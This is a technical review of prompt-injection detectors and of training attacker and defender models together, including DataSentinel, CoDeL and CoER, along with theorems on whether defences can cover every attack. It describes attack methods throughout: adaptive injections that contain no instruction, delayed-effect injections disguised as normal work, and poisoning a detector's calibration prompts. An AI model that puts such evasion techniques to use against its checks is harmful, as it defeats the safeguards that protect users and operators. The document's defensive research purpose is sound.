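The main experiment used seven tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each served as both target and injected task, giving 49 combinations. Liu and colleagues tried nine existing attacks, six written by hand and three produced by optimisation. For seven of the attacks, they built 100 contaminated texts per combination, or 34,300 in all. The other two attacks have a fixed goal, making the application refuse its work or reveal the developer's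 instruction, so they needed only 100 texts per target task, bringing the total to 35,700.

Mistral-7B was the detection model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was the backend. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across tasks for DataSentinel and the six detectors that Liu and colleagues compared with it. The false negative rates (FNR) are for NeuralExec, the most effective optimised attack.

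| Detector | FPR | FNR on NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on text embeddings | 0–73% | 24–31% |
| Mistral-7B asked for a yes-or-no verdict | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned as a classifier | 10–98% | 20–55% |
| The same classifier trained in the game | 30–72% | 13–57% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 60–100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection, untrained | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

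Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel's false negative rate was at most 7% for any attack. In their detailed results for individual task combinations, the rate was never above 2%. The detector also missed at most 1% of the texts when an optimising attacker targeted any of four backend models that were not used in its training.

There is much less evidence on false alarms than on missed attacks. DataSentinel was tested on 35,700 contaminated texts but only 700 clean ones, 100 for each task. It flagged one of the clean texts, but the true rate on such texts could be as high as about 0.8%. Even a rate of one in 700 would produce more than 1,400 false alarms in a stream of a million inputs containing 100 attacks. The clean texts were also short, mostly a sentence or two. With Llama 2 instead of Mistral-7B as the detection model, the FPR was 3%.

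Each check takes one query to the detection model, which took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 15.3 seconds for the backend model to do its work. A fine-tuned detection model with 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion cut the time to 0.7 seconds and still missed only 1% of attacks, with an average false positive rate that rounded to zero.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how DataSentinel worked. In two of the attacks, they wrote the added text by hand. In the third, an algorithm altered the whole contaminated text over 50 steps. It had full access to the detection and backend models and lacked only the secret key. The injected task was always sentiment analysis.

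They ran these attacks on DataSentinel, on untrained known-answer detection, and on a version of DataSentinel that they had fine-tuned without a simulated attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed:

| Detector | Hand-written attacks | Optimised attack, other target tasks | Optimised attack, target task also sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, untrained | 0–35% | 18–53% | 93% |
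| Fine-tuned without an attacker | 0–98% | 16–43% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 0–6% | 87% |

The attacks that DataSentinel caught would otherwise have been effective. With no detector, the backend model scored between 0.75 and 0.88 on the injected task when the target task was different. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, it scored 1.00, so about 87% of those attempts would have escaped detection and succeeded.

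The exception follows from the detection rule. An attacker who wants a good review judged "negative" can use an adversarial example, changing the words of the review until the target model misjudges it. The altered review contains no competing instruction, so the detection model returns the key, as it should. Making the detection model more susceptible to instructions cannot help, which is why all three detectors did about equally badly.

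DataSentinel fails when the injected task matches the target task and the attacker doesn't need to include an instruction. It missed none of the existing attacks that injected one sentiment task into another, because those texts still contained an instruction.

This matters for applications whose answers are worth manipulating, such as spam filters and tools that summarise product reviews. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in a wider range of tasks. They write that when the injected task matches the target task, an injection can become disinformation. For example, a web page that gives the wrong date for an event contains no instruction, but an assistant asked for the date may repeat the error. They found that many existing defences are ineffective against such injections, and they consider the problem fundamentally hard.

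### What the game contributed

Unlike an ordinary classifier, DataSentinel uses a secret-answer test and trains against an attacker. The test seems to account for more of the improvement. Known-answer detection, which uses the test without the training, flagged an average of 7.4% of clean texts. The ordinary fine-tuned classifier flagged 72%, and still flagged 53% after training against an attacker. That training also improved its recall only slightly, reducing the share of NeuralExec attacks it missed from 34% to 29%.

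One plausible reason is that the secret-answer test relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. The model learned this from an enormous amount of text, so its failure to return the key can indicate instructions of any kind. A classifier has to learn the difference between contaminated and clean inputs from its training examples.

The embedding classifier and the fine-tuned one each had only 500 clean and 500 contaminated training examples. All came from Gigaword, and the contaminated ones all used the same hand-written attack. Ayub and Majumdar had 467,057 prompts for theirs. DataSentinel started from only 500 Gigaword tasks, so the comparison shows that the secret-answer test can work with little data, but it is weaker evidence of what a well-trained classifier could do.

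A shortage of varied data also can't explain all of the classifier's errors. It flagged 55% of the clean texts in the summarisation task, which came from Gigaword, the collection it had trained on. The much simpler embedding classifier flagged none of them. Something probably went wrong in the fine-tuning, which was a single pass through the data in 500 steps of two examples each. The text classifier that Jia and colleagues later trained for comparison with AlignSentinel had an FPR of at most 3% on indirect injections, although its training data closely resembled the test data.

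Two other comparisons look similarly unfair in hindsight. Mistral-7B flagged nearly everything when asked directly whether a text contained an injected instruction. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who include three of DataSentinel's developers, asked GPT-4.1 much the same question with more careful wording. On the AgentDojo benchmark, GPT-4.1 flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. The direct question had failed because of the model and the wording. Prompt Guard's FPR of 60% or more is also far above the 2.9% that Jacob and colleagues measured at its default threshold on their own clean data. Liu and colleagues counted both of its attack labels as alarms, including the broad injection label.

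The version fine-tuned without an attacker gives the most direct evidence about the game. It flagged an average of 1.3% of clean texts, so ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the false alarms of known-answer detection. But under the adaptive attacks it was often no better than the untrained test, and it missed 98% of the instances of one hand-written attack when the target task was grammar correction. DataSentinel missed none of the hand-written attacks. If the game has a real benefit, it is resistance to attackers who know about the detector.

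The two versions differed in more than the attacker. The version without an attacker trained for 3,000 steps instead of 1,500, and its contaminated texts all had the injected task added directly, with no separator. DataSentinel trained on texts with unfamiliar strings where a separator would go. Some of its advantage may come from seeing those strings, even if they had not been optimised. Liu and colleagues did not include a version trained with random separators, which would have shown whether this was the case.

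### Agents and web pages

None of the seven tasks involved an agent. Every injected task produced text, such as a label or a summary, rather than an action, such as making a payment or sending an email. DataSentinel did much worse in later tests on agents, which were run by teams that included some of its developers.

Shi and colleagues ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo. Its false positive rate was 0.10%, but it missed 48.8% of contaminated tool outputs. It reduced the attack success rate from 54.5% to 38.6%. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four differently worded attacks worked, so an attacker has a good chance of succeeding against a detector that misses about half of contaminated outputs.

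Two studies of web agents, which browse sites and click on things for a user, show how much DataSentinel's performance depends on the amount of text it receives. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave DataSentinel separate passages such as comments, emails and pop-up text. It flagged 1.1% of the harmless passages and 18% of the malicious ones. It caught about 30% of the 601 malicious passages that contained an explicit instruction, and none of the many that didn't. Its recall was 98% on one attack that plants instructions in the elements of a page, but zero on malicious comments and pop-ups.

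Untrained known-answer detection caught nothing in that study. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model more susceptible, as intended, but not enough for instructions that blend in with an ordinary web page.

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DataSentinel on whole web pages instead of separate passages. It caught every malicious comment and pop-up, all of which it had missed in the separate passages, but it also flagged 95.5% of clean pages with comments and all clean pages with pop-ups, so this was no improvement. On an attack that changes the colours of a page's pixels, it flagged 28.5% of pages both before and after the attack, so the attack had no visible effect on its verdicts. Its accuracy over all pages was 42.5%.

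Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to the large volume of harmless text on a page. That fits the way DataSentinel works, since a model that learned to return the key after a short news text may fail to do so after a long page of menus, forms and comments. Testing suspicious segments one at a time raised the accuracy to only 60.1%. Their own detector, WebSentinel, uses GPT-4o to check whether each segment fits the rest of the page, and was 99.1% accurate on the same data. However, they designed its rules for finding segments around the five attacks in the test, so it may not be as accurate on other attacks.

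### A weakness in the test itself

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that fine-tuning does not easily remove. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) repeats this finding and treats detectors as one layer of defence, alongside controls on what an agent may do. The reviewers who accepted DataSentinel for the 2025 symposium had raised a related concern that the defence might work less well as language models get better at following instructions.

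This would be awkward, because better models usually improve a detector. It would also make error rates measured on Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, a poor guide to those of a newer detection model.

The developers' later work, PromptArmor, replaces the secret-answer test by asking a capable model whether the input contains an injection. The model also identifies the injected text, which the software removes so that the agent can continue. PromptArmor works better with stronger models. In Shi and colleagues' tests with the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean tool outputs when it answered without reasoning, while the largest, with 32 billion, almost never flagged clean outputs or missed injections.

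AlignSentinel addresses a different limitation, which Liu and colleagues had acknowledged in DataSentinel. Harmless instructions can also stop the model from returning its key, because the secret-answer test includes no information about the user's task. Liu and colleagues suggested reducing these false alarms by giving the detector more context, such as the chat history. Jia and colleagues gave AlignSentinel the higher-priority instruction along with the text being checked.

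## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

DataSentinel's training alternated between attacker and defender, but its simulated attacker could change only a short separator. In more recent experiments, the attacker is a language model that writes whole injections. During co-training, the attacker searches for inputs on which the current defender fails, the defender learns from those failures, and the attacker searches again against the improved defender. Once the defender resists every attack in a fixed set, further training on them helps little, but a co-trained attacker may keep finding new ones.

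The defender can be a separate detector. *WARD* (2026), for example, describes one for web agents that its developers repeatedly retrain against an attacker trying to evade it. Co-training can also work without changing a model's weights. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) have language models take turns improving the wording of attacks and of a prompt that asks a model to detect them.

Alternatively, a developer can train the agent itself to ignore injections. This agent raises no alarms, so it has no false positive rate. The equivalent drawback is a loss of usefulness, which developers measure in two ways. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes despite an injection, without doing what the attacker wanted.

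### DuoGuard: a classifier and a generator

DuoGuard, first released in 2025, detects harmful requests, not injected instructions. Its categories include violent crime, self-harm and jailbreaks, but none would cover an injected instruction to recommend a particular shop. It is relevant to injection detection because its developers prove a theorem about when co-training a classifier converges (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*).

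Training starts from about two million texts labelled safe or unsafe. A generator with 8 billion parameters rewrites each text eight times in a chosen language, and each rewrite is meant to keep the original label. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters then labels the rewrites. The developers add the texts it mislabels to the training data and retrain it from scratch. They also train the generator to prefer rewrites that the classifier mislabelled over those it labelled correctly.

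A generator can also fool the classifier by changing the true label, for example by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. To prevent this, the developers have an untrained copy of the generator rate how harmful each new text is, and they discard texts whose rating doesn't fit the original label. The quality of the training data therefore depends on how accurate those ratings are.

The theorem concerns this game:

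min_*C* max_*G* { avg[−log *C*(*y* | *x*)] − β KL(*G* ‖ *G*₀) }.

Here *C*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label *y* of a generated text *x*. *G* is the generator's distribution over texts, and *G*₀ is that distribution before training. The KL term measures how far *G* has moved from *G*₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium and that repeated best replies converge to it if β is large enough. The penalty prevents the endless cycling that can occur in other games. Under the penalty, the generator's best reply multiplies each text's original probability by *C*(*y* | *x*)^(−1/β) and rescales the results, which is a small change when β is large. Without the penalty, the generator would switch entirely to whichever text the classifier handles worst.

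The proof assumes that there are finitely many texts and that each player finds its exact best reply. It also assumes that the classifier gives every label a probability of at least γ, and that every text keeps an overall probability of at least α. With *N* possible texts, α can't exceed 1/*N*, so the proof requires β to be greater than 4*N*/γ. For 1,000 texts and γ = 0.01, β must exceed 400,000. At that value, training could change the relative odds of any two texts by only about 0.001%, so the generator would hardly be attacking. Training may also converge with a much smaller β, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

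On six English safety benchmarks, DuoGuard had an average F1 of 74.9%, compared with 63.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. Llama Guard 3, the larger model, scored higher on two of the six. DuoGuard led by 16 points on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and its starting data included the training sets of both.

It is also unclear how much the game contributed. The largest gains came in Spanish and German after the first round. English made up 81% of the original data but 13% of the texts added in that round, so part of the improvement may have come from more training text in the other languages.

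### CoDeL: training an agent against delayed attacks

In *CoDeL* (September 2026), Yang, Ou and colleagues train the agent itself. They began with a test of 48 scenarios from AgentDojo. Keeping the attacker's goal, the injection's location and the targeted tool the same, they rewrote each injection by hand so that the attacker's request looked like part of the normal work and the agent took several ordinary steps before doing anything harmful.

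The less obvious versions succeeded more often against all three defences for which Yang and colleagues give figures. Against PIGuard, a text classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 14.6% (7 scenarios) to 33.3% (16 scenarios). Against TSGuard, which checks an agent's individual steps, it rose from 8.3% (4 scenarios) to 54.2% (26 scenarios), and against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 6.2% to 20.8%. The sample is small, but the change for TSGuard is far too large to be chance. The defences had low error rates on the original attacks partly because those attacks were obvious.

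CoDeL's training cycle therefore favours attacks with delayed effects. Each round has three steps:

1. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, proposes 15 attacks per task. A tree search guides its choice of where the injection appears, what general method it uses and how it is worded.
2. The current agent attempts the tasks with these injections in its tool outputs. Another model judges whether each attack succeeded and when the agent first departed from the user's task.
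3. The agent learns from the results. In the first round, it imitates clean runs, runs in which it resisted, and corrected versions of runs in which it failed. In later rounds, it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward.

The search scores a branch of the tree by its success rate times the average delay, plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Suppose one method succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts with an average delay of 10% of the run, and another succeeds in 3 of 10 with a delay of 50%. Their scores before the bonus are 0.06 and 0.15, so the second method ranks higher.

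The agent's reward has separate terms for safety and task progress, plus a small penalty for badly formatted actions:

| Term | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2 (resists the injection) | −0.5 (unclear) | −8 (obeys it) |
| Progress | +1.2 (advances the task) | −0.15 (no progress) | −2.5 (wastes the step) |

An agent that resists the injection and continues its work receives a reward of 3.2, while one that resists and then wastes the step receives −0.5, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

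Yang and colleagues chose the penalty of 8 by calculating how likely an attack should be before the agent stops. Acting earns 3.2 if the content is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while stopping earns −0.5 either way. Stopping is better once the chance of an attack exceeds 3.7/13.7, or 27%.

However, the learning algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt and standardises each reward term separately before adding them, so it doesn't use these totals. If six responses resist and two obey, their standardised safety scores are 0.58 and −1.73, whether the penalty is 8 or 800. The size of the penalty matters only when some responses in the group are "unclear", so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how cautious the trained agent will be.

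Yang and colleagues compared CoDeL with nine other defences on three benchmarks, using two base models. These are some of the results on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B. SecOPD, like Meta-SecAlign, trains the model itself:

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.0% | 64.0% | 32.2% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 58.3% | 45.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
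| SecOPD | 4.6% | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |

CoDeL's main advantage is that its agent completes more tasks. SecOPD stopped almost as many attacks, but its agent completed barely a quarter of ordinary tasks. With the same base model, CoDeL's ASR on the other two benchmarks was 1.0% on InjecAgent and 4.3% on Agent Security Bench. With Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo, three of the other defences had a lower ASR than CoDeL's 5.1%, but all three completed far fewer tasks.

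The comparison gives CoDeL an advantage over the two detectors, PIGuard and TSGuard. Yang and colleagues trained CoDeL and the competing methods that change the agent's model on other tasks from each benchmark, but they used the detectors as released.

They also tested the AgentDojo-trained agent on two collections of attacks that adapt to the defence. Its ASR was 8.1% on one and 12.4% on the other, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign, the next best. On a third collection, of 132 delayed attacks, CoDeL again had the lowest ASR. But CoDeL's own search method produced those attacks, running against an agent that didn't learn, so they resemble its training attacks more than an outsider's attacks would.

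### CoER: keeping earlier opponents

CoER, also from September 2026, trains an attacker and an agent in the game described earlier, in which the attacker can adapt its injections during a task. Both players start as copies of Qwen3.5-9B. Training has three stages:

1. The attacker imitates 3,995 successful attack conversations that two stronger models produced. Otherwise it might succeed too rarely to learn from a reward that comes only at the end.
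2. Both players learn by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns 1 for a success. The agent earns 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 for carrying out the attack.
3. Attackers saved from the second stage attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent then imitates 5,760 runs, most of them under attack, in which those models finished their tasks safely.

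In the second stage, 40% of the attacked runs pair the newest attacker with the newest agent. Another 25% pair the newest agent with an earlier attacker, 25% pair the newest attacker with an earlier agent, and the remaining 10% use fixed attacks. Training against earlier attackers should keep the agent from forgetting how to resist old attacks. Training against earlier agents exposes the attacker to more varied behaviour, which should stop it from specialising in the latest agent's weaknesses.

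*CoER* gives these averages over three evaluations of 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker:

| Agent | ASR | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-trained without earlier opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-trained with earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models in the third stage. Co-training also helped by giving the agent a better starting point and by producing the attackers used to collect the demonstrations. An untrained agent that imitated demonstrations collected under fixed attacks had an attack success rate of 15.0%. Starting from the co-trained agent alone reduced this to 9.0%, and using demonstrations collected under co-trained attackers alone reduced it to 6.0%. Doing both reduced it to 0.3%.

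The tasks in this evaluation were new to the agent, but the attacker came from the second stage, whose attackers had also helped produce the agent's demonstrations. In a further test, CoER's developers froze the finished agent and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker started from a co-trained version that succeeded in only 0.36% of cases, and an attacker that almost never succeeds gets very little feedback to learn from.

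GPT-5.4, a stronger outside attacker, did much better. It attacked the agents on another benchmark, AgentLAB, with goals of a kind absent from training, and could revise each failed attack once. It succeeded in 37.4% of cases against the untrained agent, 15.8% against the co-trained one and 14.1% against the finished one, so co-training accounted for nearly all the improvement. The third stage had almost eliminated successes by the familiar attacker, but it prevented only 16 more of GPT-5.4's 949 attacks, a difference that could be chance.

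When four saved attackers each tried twice, at least one attempt succeeded against the agent in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a single attempt.

### Cycling, forgetting and unsuitable opponents

Alternating training can cycle if the defender forgets how to resist old attacks. Training against earlier opponents as well is meant to prevent this, but the evidence that it works is modest. In a comparison before CoER's third stage, the attacker succeeded in 338 of 1,187 cases when neither player had faced earlier opponents. The number fell to 332 when only the defender had faced them, 327 when only the attacker had, and 313 when both had. A difference of 25 cases is not much larger than chance would produce, and each version was trained only once.

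The attacker benefited more clearly. Its success rate against the untrained agent was 57.4% without earlier opponents and 65.7% when both players faced them.

Training curves don't show whether the players are improving or cycling, because each player's score depends on a changing opponent. In CoER, the attacker's success rate rose from 29% to 40% between the first and last quarters of co-training, but the agent was safer against a fixed attacker after training than before. In CoDeL, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds, which could mean that the agent had become robust or that the search had stopped finding new attacks.

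Yang and colleagues separated these effects by freezing one side at a time. With the agent frozen, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the search could find better attacks against a fixed agent. Without the reward for delay, the success rate levelled off near 51%.

When Yang and colleagues instead limited the attacker to AgentDojo's original attacks, its success rate in training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. That zero overstated the agent's robustness, because attacks still succeeded 9.7% of the time on the test set, compared with 4.2% after full co-training. Even so, training on fixed attacks achieved most of co-training's reduction from 36.4%. The evolving attacker may matter more for attacks unlike AgentDojo's, but they don't report how the agent trained on fixed attacks performs on those.

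A strong attacker can also be a poor choice for training a defender if its attacks are too similar. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the original agent, a Qwen3-4B model, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of training attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time after the agent was trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after it was trained on RL-Hammer's.

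He and colleagues attribute part of this gap to mode collapse, in which an attacker finds one strategy that works and repeats it, so the agent keeps learning to resist the same strategy. The usual reward encourages this because the hundredth success with a strategy is rewarded as much as the first. Both attackers' developers had tried to encourage variety, but they measured differences in wording, so an attacker could score well by rephrasing the same idea.

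PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives the attacker an extra reward when known components can't explain a new success. Its developers report an attack success rate of 0% to 10% on AgentDojo, depending on the model, against attackers that revise their injections over many attempts.

PISmith and RL-Hammer trained against a frozen agent, and the agent learned from their attacks only afterwards. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses the same one-pass order in a method called RETA. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, RETA's ASR was 11.9% and CoDeL's was 4.2%. But a version of CoDeL trained only on fixed attacks also had a lower ASR than RETA, at 9.7%, so co-training alone can't explain the gap between the two methods.

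## Theorems on whether defences can cover every attack

Co-training repeats a cycle of finding attacks and learning to resist them, much as security teams test a deployed system and fix what they find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that such a cycle will eventually stop every attack in a finite set if three premises hold. Other theorists have proved that certain filters can never stop every attack. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attacks, the defence and the model.

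### Covering a finite set of attacks

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attack surface *X* is the set of attacks that are possible against a system. An attack can include the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's tools and permissions, as well as the hostile text. The covered set *D*ₜ contains the attacks that the defence stops in round *t*. The rest of *X* is still vulnerable. The premises are:

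- Discovery: in every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that is still vulnerable.
- Repair: the developer fixes every attack that the testers find before the next round.
- Retention: an attack that the defence has learned to stop never works again.

If *X* contains *N* attacks, the theorem states that the defence will, with probability 1, cover all of them after a finite number of rounds. The proof follows one attack at a time. Its chance of surviving a round is at most 1 − ε, whatever happened before, so its chance of surviving *t* rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Retention prevents it from coming back. The chance that at least one attack survives can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so

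P(some attack is still vulnerable after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ,

which shrinks to zero.

Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), the defence covers every attack with probability at least 1 − δ after ln(*N*/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up. For 1,000 attacks (*N*), a 5% chance of discovery (ε) and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), this is ln(100,000)/0.05 = 230.3, so 231 rounds are enough.

That example requires a lot of testing. The 5% applies to every vulnerable attack, so if all 1,000 are vulnerable at the start, the testers must find at least 50 on average in the first round. If they can find only one per round, ε can't exceed 0.001 at the start, and the same formula gives 11,513 rounds.

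The theorem also doesn't account for false alarms, so blocking every input would count as full coverage. To address this, Majumdar and Chavan separately propose checking that each updated filter blocks every prompt on a growing list of attacks and allows every prompt on a list of harmless ones. A filter that passes this check can still misclassify prompts on neither list.

### An attack surface that keeps growing

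Longer conversations and documents make new attacks possible, so Majumdar and Chavan extend the theorem to an attack surface that grows without limit. If repair and retention hold, and each attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the defence will eventually cover each attack permanently, but there may never be a round in which it covers all of them at once.

Suppose that in each round ten new attacks become possible and the developer blocks the oldest one that still works. The developer eventually blocks every attack, reaching attack number 500 in round 500. But by the end of that round, 5,000 attacks have become possible and 4,500 still work. An attacker needs only one of them, so eventually blocking every attack doesn't limit the risk at any particular time.

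The attack will still be found with probability 1 if the chance of discovery declines, as long as the chances over all rounds sum to infinity. Starting from round 2, a chance of 1/*t* in round *t* is enough. If the chance is 1/*t*² instead, the sum is finite and the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. A team that runs a useful test less and less often may therefore never find an attack that the test could reveal.

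### Paraphrases, retraining and new tools

Paraphrases make repair harder when each fix stops only one wording, because every paraphrase then counts as a separate attack. Majumdar and Chavan also consider fixes that cover a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers try one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. Fixing all the attacks individually takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 families of 20 and each fix covers a family, it takes about 225 rounds.

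Rewording an attack doesn't necessarily weaken it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested an injected sentence in 90 scenarios, built from 15 product categories and 16 ways of framing the sentence. One model acted on it in 73.3% of trials and another in 30%. These were backend models, not detectors, but the results suggest that a fix tied to one wording would leave many working attacks.

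Some attacks can't be stopped without also blocking legitimate requests, unless the defence has more information. A classifier that reads only the words can't separate a legitimate sentence from an identical attack, and an agent can't always tell a true claim from a false one. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email stating that the department head has approved a travel refund. If the true and false versions look identical, the agent's chance of paying the fraudulent refund and its chance of refusing the genuine one always add up to 1. A digital signature or a question to the user could lower that total. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

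The discovery premise may fail for rare attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a commercial guardrail against jailbreaks and harmful content. One of its methods groups unusual conversations and sends a group to human reviewers only once it has at least 30 members. An attack used against a single victim would not reach that number. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over the repair. Defences can still reach full coverage eventually if some fixes fail. If half of all fixes worked and the failed ones did no damage, the bound in the earlier example would double to 461 rounds.

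Retraining a defence on new attacks can make it worse at stopping old ones. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained several defences on nine kinds of injection, one after another. On average, the three existing defences, including DataSentinel, became worse at stopping the earlier kinds. COPA, which also trains on stored examples of old attacks, became 2.8 percentage points better at stopping them. A version that kept the stored examples but used a different training objective became 23.1 points worse, so stored examples weren't enough by themselves. Retention requires that no old attack start working again, which these averages can't show. Nor can the result in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which reports that a jailbreak detector kept an F1 of 85% to 86% on its original kind of data after repeated updates.

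Even slight forgetting prevents complete coverage. In the example with 1,000 attacks, suppose that in each round testers find each vulnerable attack with a probability of exactly 5%, and each covered attack has a 0.1% chance of becoming vulnerable again. In the long run, about 20 attacks will be vulnerable at any time, a share of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05).

A detector's behaviour can also change when its developer replaces the backend model without changing the detector. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity to identify harmful prompts. They updated the model but kept each detector and its threshold fixed. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one of 18 comparisons, the detector instead became much more permissive. Resetting the threshold with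 stored harmless prompts restored the intended false positive rate, but an attacker who could tamper with 1% of those prompts could make the detector miss more than 98% of harmful prompts.

Adding tools to an assistant enlarges its attack surface. An injection that could only distort an email summary may be able to move money once the assistant has a payment tool. Because tools are part of an attack's definition, this counts as a new attack and doesn't violate retention. But a guarantee for the assistant without the payment tool no longer applies once the tool is added.

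### Paying for discovery and repair

Majumdar and Chavan also model how much a defender should spend, using a Stackelberg game. The defender first pays for testing and incident response, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a vulnerability. If the attacker finds it at rate *A* and the defender at rate *m*, the attacker is first with probability *A*/(*A* + *m*). In that case, the attacker benefits until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/μ on average.

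The attacker's best choice is not to search if *m*μ ≥ θ, where θ is the value of access per unit of time multiplied by the search rate that one unit of money buys. Because the condition depends on a product, the defender can often save money by improving both discovery and repair. Suppose θ is 4, both rates start at 1, and raising either rate by 1 costs 1. Raising discovery alone to 4 would cost 3, but raising both rates to 2 would cost 2, which is the least the defender can spend to deter the attacker. If a unit of discovery costs κ and a unit of repair costs η, the cheapest discovery rate is *m* = √(ηθ/κ) and the cheapest repair rate is μ = √(κθ/η), unless one of these is below its starting value.

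Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. If each unit of compromise time costs the defender 8, deterrence is the best choice in this example only if discovery costs at most 1 per unit or repair costs at most 0.25. At higher prices, the defender may improve both and tolerate some attacks. With discovery at 1.5 per unit, their formulas give:

| Cost per unit of repair | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average compromise time, counting failed attacks as zero |
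|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.03 | 33% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |

When repair becomes cheaper, the defender chooses faster repair and slower discovery. Faster repair makes attacks less profitable, but slower discovery gives the attacker a better chance of making a discovery first. These effects on the chance of compromise cancel out, so compromises become shorter but no rarer. If the defender kept discovery at 1.72, faster repair would also make compromises rarer.

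These numbers are illustrative, and the game assumes that harm grows with the time the attacker has access. This assumption fits an attacker who has planted instructions in an agent's memory. It doesn't fit an injection that causes a single payment, because the damage happens at once and faster repair wouldn't help the victim.

### Vassilev's theorem about fixed guardrails

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt that violates a policy. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. It assumes that prompts can have any length, that infinitely many violate the policy, and that a checker accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof. A second version assumes that prompt length is limited but that there are far fewer guardrails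 than possible prompts.

The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". This must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

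The proof shows that the checker can't prove how complex some forbidden prompts are, but the checker may still recognise them as forbidden. For example, if a policy bans every prompt containing a certain phrase, a simple text search catches all of them, even though there are infinitely many. The finite version has the same gap, because one rule can cover many prompts.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more precise condition for a model that can output any finite string. A perfect filter for its outputs exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable if the programs are unrestricted. Any filter that catches every harmful program must also block infinitely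 many harmless outputs.

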